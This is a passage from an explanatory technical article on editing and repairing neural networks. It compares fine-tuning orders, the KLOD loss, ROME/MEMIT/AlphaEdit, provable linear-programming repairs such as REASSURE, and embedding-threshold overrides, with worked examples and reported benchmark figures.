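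The two-weight model from earlier shows why the order matters. Correcting $a=(1,1)$ to "yes" moved the weights from $(1,-2)$ to $(2,-1)$ and made the neighbor $b=(1,0.8)$ wrong. If the developers now train on $b$ as a second correction, subtracting $b$ changes the weights to $(1,-1.8)$, and $b$ scores −0.44, which is correctly "no". But the score of $a$ drops to −0.8, which undoes the first correction. If the developers instead keep alternating between the two, taking a step whenever an answer is wrong, both are right after 26 passes, with weights $(-1,1.2)$. But the score of the unrelated input $(1,-1)$, which nobody trained on, has fallen from 3 to −2.2, so its answer is now wrong.

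Real models forget in the same way. The researchers trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 ZsRE edits, one example per step, and changed only the order. Reliability was 75.3% with depth-first training and 99.7% with breadth-first training, while generality rose from 67.2% to 91.8%. Reliability rose even more for Mistral-7B (from 41.1% to 100%) and Qwen2.5-7B (from 58.7% to 99.8%).

They also split the 1,000 edits into five groups and checked each group at the end of training on Llama.

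| Order | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 51% | 71% | 76% | 86% | 96% |
| All together, five passes | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

With one-at-a-time training, the model had forgotten about half of the first group by the time it finished the last.

These figures are for FT-M, which trains on the whole answer. The order made little difference to FT-L, which trains on only the last token of the answer, or to RoseLoRA, which lets very few weights change. Both methods' scores stayed close to zero on most tests. Poor results for "fine-tuning" in older comparisons may therefore reflect other design choices as well as the order.

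### Batch size and the choice of layer

Training on all the edits together did not by itself preserve the model's general capability. The researchers measured this as the average score on five tests: MMLU, short factual questions, film-review sentiment, German–English translation and school mathematics. The unedited Llama scored 57.3. After 1,000 ZsRE edits, it scored 28.3 with depth-first training and 39.3 with breadth-first.

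Larger batches recovered much of this loss. A step on one example also fits the peculiarities of its wording, and averaging the gradients of many examples cancels some of these. Generality fell slightly with larger batches, perhaps because each edit then had fewer steps of its own.

To find out which weights to train, the researchers tried five locations in each of Llama's 32 layers, 160 in total, and trained each one separately on 1,000 edits. The model learned nearly every edit at nearly every location, so reliability did little to help them choose. Generality was highest when they trained early layers, around the third to the eighth, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. The model kept its general capability best when they trained later layers, and when they trained a single weight matrix instead of a whole layer.

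LocFT-BF trains breadth-first, in batches, and updates only a chosen part of the model, which in Llama is one matrix in layer 22. It is designed mainly to preserve general capability, since training on extra wordings can recover some of the corrections' ability to carry over to other phrasings.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained a few new facts into Llama-3.1-8B by adding LoRA weights to the early, middle or late part of the model, or to all of it. They too found that the late part learned facts best of the three, while the early part did poorly. Adding LoRA weights throughout the model worked better still, reaching 89.6% on direct and reworded questions. The poor result for early layers is hard to reconcile with the high generality that the LocFT-BF researchers found there. The experiments differed in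 several ways, including the number of examples per fact, so neither settles which layer a developer should choose for another model.

Training all the weights removes the need to choose which ones to train, but it reduces general capability. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama, full fine-tuning reached 95.1% on paraphrases, compared with 71.5% for LocFT-BF in the same software. The general capability score was 31.5 after full fine-tuning and 56.6 after LocFT-BF. Qwen2.5-7B lost much less under full fine-tuning, with its general capability score falling from 58.5 to 53.5.

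### A hundred thousand edits

The main experiment compared LocFT-BF with six other editing methods on the same three language models, using 3,000 edits from each of three datasets. LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of model and dataset, never below 98.8%, and led the next-best method by an average of 33.7 percentage points.

The researchers then raised the number of ZsRE edits to 100,000. On Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, reliability stayed close to 100% and general capability stayed close to its original level. The two strongest competing methods lost capability sharply after about 20,000 edits. In the largest run, with 100,000 edits to a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, reliability was 99.8% and generality was 57.6%. General capability fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

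None of these results include locality. The researchers measured general capability instead, which they considered a more direct and rigorous test of whether editing disturbs unrelated knowledge. Jeong and colleagues later ran LocFT-BF on Llama with 3,000 edits per dataset and measured both. Their locality score is the share of predicted tokens that the edits left unchanged, so an unedited model scores 100%.

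| Dataset | Reliability | Locality | General capability (62.1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 99.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| ZsRE | 99.9% | 51.2% | 62.1 |
| WikiBigEdit | 99.9% | 35.2% | 61.8 |

After the CounterFact edits, only 1.9% of Llama's predictions for neighbors stayed the same. Some of the old predictions were surely wrong, but with so few unchanged, nearly all the right ones must have changed too.

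*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* reports a similar result from a separate experiment. Fine-tuning one part of Llama-3 on 10,000 CounterFact edits resulted in 99.99% reliability and 4.9% locality.

WikiBigEdit is the most relevant of the three datasets for ordinary corrections, because its edits are real facts from Wikipedia. The damage was smaller than with CounterFact's false facts, but almost two-thirds of the predictions on WikiBigEdit's locality prompts still changed.

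### Why general capability can stay high

A capability score may be a poor measure of locality. In the ZsRE row, almost half of the predictions on unrelated questions changed, while the average score on the five broad tests moved by only 0.01 points.

One reason is that most of the broad tests look very different from the corrections. A film review or a German sentence to translate has a different form from CounterFact's unfinished statements and needs a different kind of answer. Its gradient similarity to the edits is probably low, so thousands of training steps on short factual prompts can leave the model's answers to it mostly unchanged. Only one of the five tests consists of short factual questions, so it makes up only a fifth of the average.

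The scores also measure different things. Locality falls whenever a predicted token changes, even if both answers are wrong or the old one was only slightly more probable, whereas a multiple-choice score falls only when the model stops choosing the right option. Some loss of locality is therefore harmless to users, though this can't explain a score as low as 1.9%.

An average score can also hide serious damage to one ability. *Massive Editing* fine-tuned Phi-2, a small language model, on 10,000 ZsRE edits and reported each test score separately. Accuracy on film-review sentiment barely changed, from 89.6% to 89.3%, but accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 60.8% to 1.5%. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so the edited model had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

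Jeong and colleagues' counts of switches to the new answer, mentioned earlier, include a variant of LocFT-BF with 2.0% locality on CounterFact, meaning that 98% of its predictions for neighbors had changed. In 19% of all cases, the model switched to the new answer from the edit paired with that neighbor, and in 79% it switched to something else. The 79% could include answers from the other 2,999 edits, because the researchers checked only for the paired answer. On ZsRE, switches to the paired answer made up less than 0.1%.

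The two studies conflict on one point, Llama's general capability after training on CounterFact. *Fine-tuning Done Right* reports a fall from 57.3 to 57.1, while Jeong and colleagues measured a fall from 62.1 to 41.9. Both used the same five tests, and Jeong and colleagues ran the original code with the published settings. The cause is unclear, but it may be a difference in the evaluation or in the training data, such as whether each answer ends with a token that marks where to stop. Whatever the cause, the loss of locality also appears on the two datasets where the studies agree about capability.

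### KLOD

Earlier sections described how cross-entropy keeps pushing after the right answer is already on top, and how it can reshuffle the other answers. KLOD, the loss that Jeong and colleagues propose, addresses both problems. It uses the same matrix, batches and breadth-first order as LocFT-BF but replaces cross-entropy with three terms:

$$L_{\text{KLOD}}=L_{\text{odds}}+0.6\,L_{\text{nt}}+1.2\,L_{\text{prefix}}$$

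The first term raises the probability $p$ of the right answer, but only up to a threshold $\alpha$:

$$L_{\text{odds}}=\max\!\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

With the usual setting, $\alpha=0.85$, the first logarithm is 1.73. If the model gives "Andy Burnham" a probability of 0.01, the second logarithm is −4.60 and the loss is 6.33. Once the probability reaches 0.85, the loss is zero and this term stops changing the model's weights. If the answer has several tokens, each must reach 0.85 separately. Sinitsin and colleagues' stopping rule works on the same principle but ends training sooner.

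The second term, $L_{\text{nt}}$, penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of the other answers. It is the same KL divergence that Jeong and colleagues used to measure drift, but without the right answer. In the earlier example, Starmer, Sunak and Johnson began with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.03. If Burnham's probability rises and these three shrink in proportion, $L_{\text{nt}}$ is zero. If they end at 0.01, 0.08 and 0.01, it is about 1.8.

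The KL penalty leaves out the right answer because it would otherwise penalize the increase in Burnham's probability, which is the purpose of the training.

The third term, $L_{\text{prefix}}$, applies to the question itself. A language model predicts a next token at every position, including those in the middle of the prompt. For example, after "Who is the prime", it predicts "minister". Correcting the answer is no reason to change this prediction, so the term penalizes any change in it.

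Jeong and colleagues removed terms one at a time to see what each contributed. The table gives their results for 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama. Reliability was at least 99.6% in every row.

| Loss | Generality | Locality | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (LocFT-BF) | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| $L_{\text{odds}}$ only | 61.7% | 2.0% | 44.2 |
| $L_{\text{odds}}$ and $L_{\text{prefix}}$ | 52.7% | 9.2% | 60.8 |
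| $L_{\text{odds}}$ and $L_{\text{nt}}$ | 52.1% | 41.3% | 60.7 |
| All three, $\alpha=0.85$ | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8 |
| All three, $\alpha$ close to 1 | 62.4% | 19.5% | 57.7 |

Stopping early barely improved locality on its own. Most of the improvement came from constraining the other answers to stay the same. The third row is another case of poor locality despite high capability. The model scored within 1.4 points of its original level on the broad tests but kept only 9% of its predictions for neighbors.

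KLOD's usual setting raises locality from 1.9% to 44.8% but lowers generality from 55.8% to 47.4%. This tradeoff is familiar, but the loss of generality depends partly on the chosen threshold. With the threshold close to 1, KLOD beats cross-entropy on generality, locality and capability. On Qwen2.5-7B, the usual setting raises both generality (from 55.2% to 68.1%) and locality (from 8.1% to 29.5%).

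On CounterFact, the second term helped most when the unedited model gave the new answer a low probability. Jeong and colleagues divided the edits into four groups by this probability, and adding the term raised locality by 45.7 points in the lowest group and 33.3 in the highest. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that improbable words spread most after training. ZsRE showed no such pattern, perhaps because far fewer of its answers have a very low probability before editing.

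KLOD kept its advantage over LocFT-BF as the number of edits grew. After 150,000 ZsRE edits, KLOD's locality was around 60% and LocFT-BF's was around 30%, while both had reliability of about 90%. KLOD takes roughly twice as long per edit because it also computes the old model's probabilities, but each edit on Llama still took less than 0.6 seconds.

Even with KLOD, more than half of Llama's predictions for CounterFact neighbors changed. A developer could not call that a clean fix.

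### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Other researchers have tried to limit the damage by calculating the weight change directly. To find the layers that hold a fact, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name until the model lost the answer, then restored the model's internal values a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. For facts about a named subject, the most important values were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Their methods, ROME and MEMIT, change the weights in those layers.

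As described earlier, these methods treat the matrix as a store that returns a value for each key, where the key is the layer's input at the end of the subject's name. Liu and colleagues show that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all solve versions of one problem. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys of the edited subjects, let $R$ contain the changes wanted in their outputs, and let $K_0$ contain the keys of ordinary text. The weight change $\Delta$ should make the following sum small:

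$$\lambda_1\,\lVert \Delta K-R\rVert^2+\lambda_2\,\lVert \Delta K_0\rVert^2$$

The first part measures how far the edits are from succeeding, and the second measures how much the outputs for ordinary text change. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between them.

- ROME corresponds to making $\lambda_1$ extremely large. The edit has to succeed exactly, and the method does as little damage as it can within that limit.
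- MEMIT keeps both constants finite, so an edit may fall slightly short if that protects other outputs.
- AlphaEdit corresponds to making $\lambda_2$ extremely large. It allows only changes that leave the outputs for the protected keys as they were.

AlphaEdit does this by projection, which removes every part of the weight change that would affect a protected key. In the two-weight model, suppose the developers want to correct $a$ and protect $b=(1,0.8)$. Only changes along $(0.8,-1)$, which is at a right angle to $b$, leave $b$'s score unchanged. Raising $a$'s score by 2 then requires a change of $(-8,10)$, which gives the weights $(-7,8)$. This is the solution from the earlier section. It keeps $b$'s score at −0.6, but projection guarantees nothing for inputs outside the protected list, and the unrelated input's score falls from 3 to −15.

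In a real model, the list also has to be approximate. The matrix in Llama-3-8B takes inputs of 14,336 numbers, and ordinary text produces far more keys than that, so hardly any direction is completely unused. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions the keys barely use as free.

The table compares the methods after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct. The 2025 columns come from *Fine-tuning Done Right* and the 2026 columns from Jeong and colleagues.

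| Method | Reliability, 2025 | Capability, 2025 | Reliability, 2026 | Locality, 2026 | Capability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 57.3 | 0.9% | 100% | 62.1 |
| ROME | – | – | 15.4% | 1.0% | 17.5 |
| MEMIT | 71.9% | 19.3 | – | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 94.3% | 54.1 | 80.3% | 15.8% | 25.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.7% | 57.1 | 99.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| KLOD | – | – | 99.7% | 44.8% | 60.8 |

AlphaEdit kept more of the neighbor predictions than LocFT-BF but learned fewer of the edits. Its capability scores differ between the studies even more than LocFT-BF's do, which suggests that the studies' disagreement about capability is not specific to fine-tuning.

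AlphaEdit's reliability also depends heavily on the model. In Jeong and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, it was 88.1% after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 0% after 3,000. In the 2025 study, it was 6.7% on Mistral-7B after 3,000 edits. Fine-tuning on all the edits together gave much steadier reliability across models.

### How damage builds up when corrections keep arriving

In a live product, corrections arrive over time. Liu and colleagues studied how the weights change when developers apply thousands of corrections one after another with methods like MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They compared three ways of calculating each update.

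The simplest method ignores earlier edits. A second, which AlphaEdit normally uses, also protects the keys of earlier edits. The third, which Liu and colleagues propose, always produces the same weights as a single calculation on all the edits so far.

A worst case with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the weight starts at 0, and every edit has the same key and is meant to raise the output by 1.

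| Update | Change at edit $t$ | Weight after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | $1/2$ | 500 |
| Protects earlier keys | $1/(t+1)$ | 6.5 |
| Same as one joint calculation | $1/(t(t+1))$ | 0.999 |

The first method repeats the full update each time, so the weight grows in proportion to the number of edits. Protecting earlier keys makes each update smaller than the last, so the total grows only logarithmically. The joint calculation measures each requested change from the original weight and subtracts what earlier edits already supplied, so the total never exceeds 1. Liu and colleagues prove matching upper bounds for full weight matrices.

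To get the joint result without storing every edit, they keep two running sums. If edit $i$ has key $k_i$ and asks for a change $r_i$ in the output, the weights after $j$ edits are

$$W_j=W_0+B_jA_j^{-1},\qquad A_j=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j}k_ik_i^\top+\lambda_2K_0K_0^\top,\qquad B_j=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j}r_ik_i^\top$$

Each new correction adds one term to each sum. The order of the terms doesn't change the sum, so a later correction doesn't overwrite an earlier one just because it came later.

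The limits assume that keys and requested changes stay within a fixed size. That assumption fails once a model begins to collapse, so the theory explains which method should last longest but can't predict when the others will fail. In the experiments, methods that ignored earlier edits usually broke down within a few hundred edits. The version of MEMIT that protected earlier keys lasted for thousands, but at around 6,000 edits its weights grew dramatically and its accuracy on film-review sentiment fell sharply. Trimming each update, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero, postponed the collapse by only a few hundred edits.

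With the joint version of MEMIT, Qwen3-8B had a reliability of 98.8% after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Between those two points, its MMLU score fell from 72.5% to 70.5% and its locality from 11.3% to 8.8%. The low locality figures are hard to interpret because even an unedited model often fails such a strict test, as LLaDA did, but the last 9,000 edits lowered locality by only a few points.

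Rounding errors can build up over this many edits. One faster way of calculating the same update carries them from each edit into the next, and after 10,000 edits its reliability was 81.2% instead of 91.3%. The result is also exact only when each layer's calculation is independent of the others, which is not normally the case in MEMIT.

To handle a stream of corrections, developers can keep all the earlier ones, add the new ones, and fine-tune on the whole collection again. LocFT-BF took about 0.4 seconds per edit on Llama with CounterFact, so a run with 3,000 edits lasts about 20 minutes. Repeating that for every new correction would be wasteful, but developers can collect corrections for a day or a week and train once. Urgent corrections would need a temporary override until the next run.

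### Scores with part of the answer supplied

Many published success rates come from an easier task than answering a user's question. The usual scoring method, called teacher forcing, gives the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer. If that answer is "Andy Burnham", the model is given "Andy" before it has to predict "Burnham", even if it would have started with "Keir" when answering a user. *The Mirage of Model Editing* found that this inflates success rates even for single edits, as in the MEND results described earlier.

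*Massive Editing* scored each method both ways after 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3.

| Method and scoring | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, earlier tokens supplied | 99.9% | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuning, model writes the answer | 100% | 54.4% | 13.5% |
| MEMIT, earlier tokens supplied | 88.3% | 71.9% | 54.9% |
| MEMIT, model writes the answer | 75.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

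Fine-tuning's reliability was the same either way, but its generality fell by more than a third. Locality fell from about 54% to less than 14% for both methods. One wrong token early in an answer can change everything after it, and supplying the correct tokens prevents that.

On CounterFact, the two kinds of scoring gave nearly identical reliability, probably because nearly all the answers are a single token, which leaves no earlier part of the answer for the tester to supply. Among Jeong and colleagues' 3,000 edits per dataset, 1.3% of the CounterFact answers had more than one token, compared with 77.1% of the ZsRE answers.

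Lenient scoring does not explain LocFT-BF's high reliability, because the models in *Fine-tuning Done Right* wrote their own answers. In a smaller test by Jeong and colleagues, Llama also wrote the corrected CounterFact answer in 99.8% of 500 cases. The locality scores are less certain because Jeong and colleagues measured them only with the earlier tokens supplied. Users would probably see more answers change than is implied by KLOD's 86.5% locality on ZsRE, the best in their comparison.

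## Can a repair be proved to leave other inputs alone?

Researchers can prove that a repair fixes every input on a list, or every input in a region they can describe exactly. For some small networks, they can also prove that the outputs outside that region stay almost entirely the same. The proofs rely on one common type of network being linear on each of many pieces of its input space.

### Linear regions

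This type of network consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a linear region. Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides like a polygon but in any number of dimensions.

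Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a tiny network. For inputs between 0 and 2, it computes

$$y=-\max(0,x)+\max(0,x-1)$$

Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is on, so $y=-x$. Between 1 and 2 both are on, and $y=-x+(x-1)=-1$.

Within one region, finding a repair takes only simple algebra. But the weights also determine where the regions begin and end. Changing the second unit to $\max(0,2x-1)$ changes its output and also makes it switch on at 0.5 instead of 1. A method that changes weights freely therefore has to consider every combination of units being on or off. Goldberger and colleagues tried this in 2020, using a verification program to search for the smallest weight change that would provably correct the listed inputs. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, it repaired only three inputs in a few days on an aircraft network.

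### Repair by linear program

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the problem by separating the choice of region from the computed value:

1. Make two copies of the network. One copy, the activation channel, decides which units are on. The other, the value channel, uses that pattern to compute the output. While both have the original weights, the pair gives the original outputs.
2. Choose one layer of the value channel to change. The activation channel stays fixed, so the units no longer switch, and the output changes exactly in proportion to the changes in that layer's weights.
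3. Write the wanted answers as inequalities. For a classifier, the right class must score higher than every other class.
4. Use a linear-programming solver, which finds the best solution to a set of linear inequalities, to compute the smallest weight change that satisfies them all. If no change to that layer would work, the solver proves it.

In the tiny network, suppose the output should be between −1 and −0.8 at $x=0.5$, and between −0.2 and 0 at $x=1.5$. Let $u$ and $v$ be the changes in the two units' weights on $x$. The inequalities are

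$$-1\le-0.5-0.5u\le-0.8,\qquad -0.2\le-1-1.5u+1.5v\le0$$

The smallest total change is $u=0.6$ and $v\approx1.13$, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

Both requests succeed, but other outputs change too. Between 0 and 1, the output is now $-1.6x$ instead of $-x$. The two pieces no longer meet at 1, where the output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) later removed the need for the second copy. Its method adds inequalities that hold each unit on or off for each listed input, so the repaired network remains an ordinary one, without jumps.

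### Listed points and whole regions

The same method can repair infinitely many inputs at once. Suppose every input from 0.5 to 1.5 should give an output between −0.8 and −0.4. The network is linear from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5, and a linear function reaches its extremes at the ends of a segment, so it is enough to check both ends of each segment. Lowering the first unit's weight by 0.2 satisfies all four conditions. When the input has more dimensions, the points to check are the corners of polytopes, and their number grows so fast that Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair only lines and flat slices.

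A proof is much more useful for a region of inputs than for a list, because testing can't cover a region with infinitely many inputs. For a list, developers can fine-tune the model and then run it on every input, which is just as conclusive as a proof. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur even count fine-tuning as provable repair if it continues until the model gets every listed image right. A solver still helps with a list by finding a small change or showing that none exists.

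Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning on three networks. The last two columns give the accuracy lost on inputs outside the repair, in percentage points. A range means they tried two fine-tuning settings.

| Network | Weights | What they repaired | Time | Loss, provable repair | Loss, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, photographs | 727,626 | 752 photographs | 8 min | 5.3 | 13.4–15.4 |
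| Digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 lines from clear to foggy images | 11 min | 2.4 | 3.2–31.4 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft | 13,350 | Ten flat slices of the input space | 21 s | 0 | 11.9 |

The SqueezeNet result is for the best of ten layers, measured on only about 500 images. For the digits, the better fine-tuning setting raised accuracy on other foggy images from 19.5% to 79.5% in under two seconds, while the provable repair reached 62.4%. The proof covered every amount of fog along the 100 lines, but it did not make the repair work better on other digits.

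### Small weight changes with large effects

The solver keeps the weight change small to try to preserve other outputs. De Cao and colleagues' results showed that this is weak protection, and verification-based repairs have the same weakness. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) examined digit classifiers that Goldberger and colleagues had repaired to change their answers on images planted as a watermark. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 96.8% to 87.5% after one change, 57.1% after five and 5.1% after 100.

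In *Incorrect by Construction*, Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a logic solver to make a network classify one picture of a 1 as a 7. They allowed changes only to the biases, the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums. They also required the network to keep classifying one example of each digit correctly, including another 1. The solver guaranteed all eleven answers, but accuracy on 1s overall dropped considerably.

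### A patch for one region

Fu and Li leave the original weights alone. Their method, REASSURE, adds a small network that is active almost only in the faulty region:

1. Find the linear region $A$ that contains the mistake, and write it as a set of inequalities.
2. Use a linear program to find a correction $p(x)=cx+d$ that makes the output acceptable everywhere in $A$, with the smallest possible maximum change.
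3. Build a support network $g$ that equals 1 in $A$ and drops to 0 outside it. A number $\gamma$ sets the slope, so that $g$ is zero wherever the input breaks one of the inequalities by at least $1/\gamma$.
4. Add the following patch to the original output:

$$h(x)=\max(0,\,p(x)+Kg(x)-K)-\max(0,\,-p(x)+Kg(x)-K)$$

Here $K$ is at least as large as $|p(x)|$ for every allowed input $x$. In $A$, where $g=1$, the $K$ terms cancel and $h=p$. Where $g=0$, both maxima are zero and the patch does nothing.

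For example, take the network $\max(0,x_1+2x_2-1)+\max(0,2x_1-x_2)$, with both inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose its output should never exceed 2. At $(0.9,0.9)$ the output is 2.6. Both units are on there, so the output in that region is $3x_1+x_2-1$. The patch $-\frac12x_1-\frac12x_2$ lowers it to 1.7 at that point and to at most 2 in the whole region. (Fu and Li also require an output of at least 0. Their patch misses this at $(0.2,0.4)$, where the output falls to −0.3, but $0.25-1.25x_1$ would satisfy both limits.)

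Besides correcting $A$ itself, the method comes with a guarantee about other inputs. For a given specification and faulty region, there is a number $\Gamma$ such that, for every $\gamma\ge\Gamma$:

- In every linear region that does not touch $A$, the outputs are exactly the same as before.
- Every region that touches $A$ and met the specification before the repair still meets it.

Fu and Li prove that $\Gamma$ exists but don't say how large it is, so a developer who picks $\gamma=10$ can't tell from the theorem whether that is enough. Outputs in touching regions may also change, as long as they still meet the specification.

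The specification covers one set of inputs and sets one requirement for their outputs, so it leaves out neighbors that need a different answer. Suppose the developers patch a region so that the network classifies its images as 4s, and the next region contains 9s that the network already classifies correctly. The network's output can't change abruptly at the border, so if "4" scores clearly higher than "9" there after the repair, the network will also classify a thin strip of the 9s as 4s. A larger $\gamma$ makes the strip thinner but never removes it.

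In experiments, the side effects were very small. Fu and Li repaired a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units on 100 test images it had misclassified, and its accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. Those images were part of the 10,000-image test set, so they account for the whole gain, and the patches evidently did almost nothing for other misclassified digits. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 81.9%, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's method lowered it to 96.1%.

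They also tested larger repairs on AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million weights. To keep the computation manageable, they attached the patch near the end of the network, so the locality guarantee applies to the network's internal features rather than to the images. After 50 corrections, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3% with patching and to 66.9% with fine-tuning.

### Larger networks

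Today's language models and many image classifiers are transformers, which contain nonlinear functions other than ReLU, so REASSURE does not work on them. Researchers instead change only the last layer or a few late layers. A classifier's scores depend linearly on its last layer's weights, whatever the earlier layers do, so a linear program can still find an exact repair for listed inputs.

Nawas and colleagues applied this to ViT-L/32, an image classifier with about 300 million weights. They corrected 10,000 weather-damaged images from 20 classes in 52 minutes. Accuracy fell by 0.02 points on ordinary photographs and rose by 31.7 points on other damaged images of the same classes. Fine-tuning all layers on a smaller set of 6,000 images lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 76.7 points. Most of that difference came from the choice of layer. Fine-tuning only the last layer on all 10,000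 images lowered that accuracy by 3.2 points and generalized slightly better to other damaged images. The result also depends on the type of network. On ResNet152, an older design, the linear program lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 11.3 points after only 2,000 corrections.

By 2025, researchers had applied these methods to modern language models. Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, edited Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with linear programs whose size depends only on the edited layers. The guarantee covers how much each word in a listed sentence contributes to the model's judgment of that sentence, as measured by a standard method for explaining predictions. It does not cover other wordings of the sentence.

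In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired the answers themselves in two text classifiers, BERT and DistilBERT, which have roughly 110 and 66 million weights. They changed one matrix near the end of each model to correct its answers on sentences that an attacker had altered slightly without changing the meaning. They gave the solver that computed the change a list of ordinary inputs whose answers had to stay the same. The solver works with a linear approximation of the network, so they checked the listed answers on the real network afterwards. In all four tests, every listed answer was right.

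| Task and model | Corrected inputs | Protected inputs | Accuracy on other ordinary inputs | Accuracy on other altered sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 108 | 800 | 98.2% → 91.4% | 22.3% → 69.0% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 105 | 800 | 98.5% → 92.7% | 23.2% → 64.7% |
| Entailment, DistilBERT | 47 | 200 | 99.2% → 83.8% | 37.4% → 44.1% |
| Entailment, BERT | 50 | 200 | 99.0% → 86.2% | 39.3% → 47.9% |

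Entailment means judging whether one sentence follows from another. The repair was perfect on both lists, but accuracy on other ordinary inputs fell by 6 to 15 points. Without the protected list, accuracy on those inputs fell to nearly zero. Adding inputs to the protected list helps, but protecting one neighbor can make the model worse on an unlisted input, as happened in the two-weight model.

### Paraphrases, viewpoints and aircraft

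To prove that the prime minister correction reaches every paraphrase, developers would have to describe all the paraphrases in terms of the numbers that the model receives, and nobody knows how to do this. A region drawn around the corrected question wouldn't work, because "Who is the UK PM?" shares few words with it, while replacing "the UK" with "Canada" changes the right answer. Hsu and colleagues certify that the answer can't change within a small region around each corrected sentence's internal representation, but nothing ensures that a paraphrase falls inside that region.

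Images present the same problem. Sotoudeh and Thakur could specify a straight line from a clear digit to a foggy copy because the points along it are images with plausible amounts of fog. But if the line runs between photographs of a stop sign from two angles, the points along it are the two photographs overlaid, not views from the angles in between.

Some systems, however, have only a few inputs, each with a fixed meaning. HCAS, a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system, uses a network that receives another aircraft's position, $x$ and $y$, and its heading, $\psi$. One safety rule is that if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice should be "strong right". Fu and Li wrote the condition as a box:

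$$10\le x\le5000,\quad 10\le y\le5000,\quad -\pi\le\psi\le-\tfrac{\pi}{2}$$

The box contains every situation that the rule covers. The repair fixed all 87 faulty linear regions found in it in 2.5 seconds. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, and none of the 79 correct regions checked for the mirror-image rule became faulty. However, the patches added about 66 parameters per region, or about 5,700 in total, to a network that had about 3,000.

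Fairness rules can be similarly precise, such as a rule that two applicants who differ only in sex must get the same decision. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports repairs that generalize to up to 93.16% of the input space.

Even a precise rule can cover too large a set of inputs for the available methods. The full ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair it only on ten two-dimensional slices. The repair corrected 5,176 of the 5,466 known violations of the safety rule outside those slices, leaving 290.

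## When is it better to overrule the model's answer?

An exact-match lookup table guarantees that every input it doesn't list gets the same answer as before, which no repair method can yet guarantee for a large language model. But the table misses every rewording, and unless the software ignores punctuation, it fails even when a user leaves off the question mark.

An exact match is enough when the same input recurs unchanged, such as a product name that a translation model always gets wrong. For most questions, developers have to loosen the match. The software then needs a way to identify inputs that are close enough to a stored correction, and many of an override's mistakes come from this step.

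### When "close enough" goes wrong

The usual method turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a neural network so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software applies a stored correction when the distance between the new question's embedding and the stored question's embedding is below a threshold. Suppose the distances from "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" are as follows (the numbers are invented).

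| New question | Should get "Andy Burnham"? | Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who was the prime minister of the UK in 2025?" | no | 0.20 | no | **yes** | **yes** |
| "Who is the UK PM?" | yes | 0.35 | **no** | yes | yes |
| "Who is the prime minister of Canada?" | no | 0.45 | no | no | **yes** |
| "Who runs the British government?" | yes | 0.60 | **no** | **no** | yes |

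Bold marks the errors. Every threshold gets at least two of the four questions wrong. A threshold low enough to spare both neighbors (below 0.20) misses both paraphrases, and one high enough to catch both paraphrases (above 0.60) also catches both neighbors.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states the general rule that any similarity threshold loose enough to accept a true paraphrase of the stored question also accepts every question that is at least as similar, even one that needs a different answer. Such questions are common because an added condition, such as "in 2025", can change the answer while barely changing the embedding.

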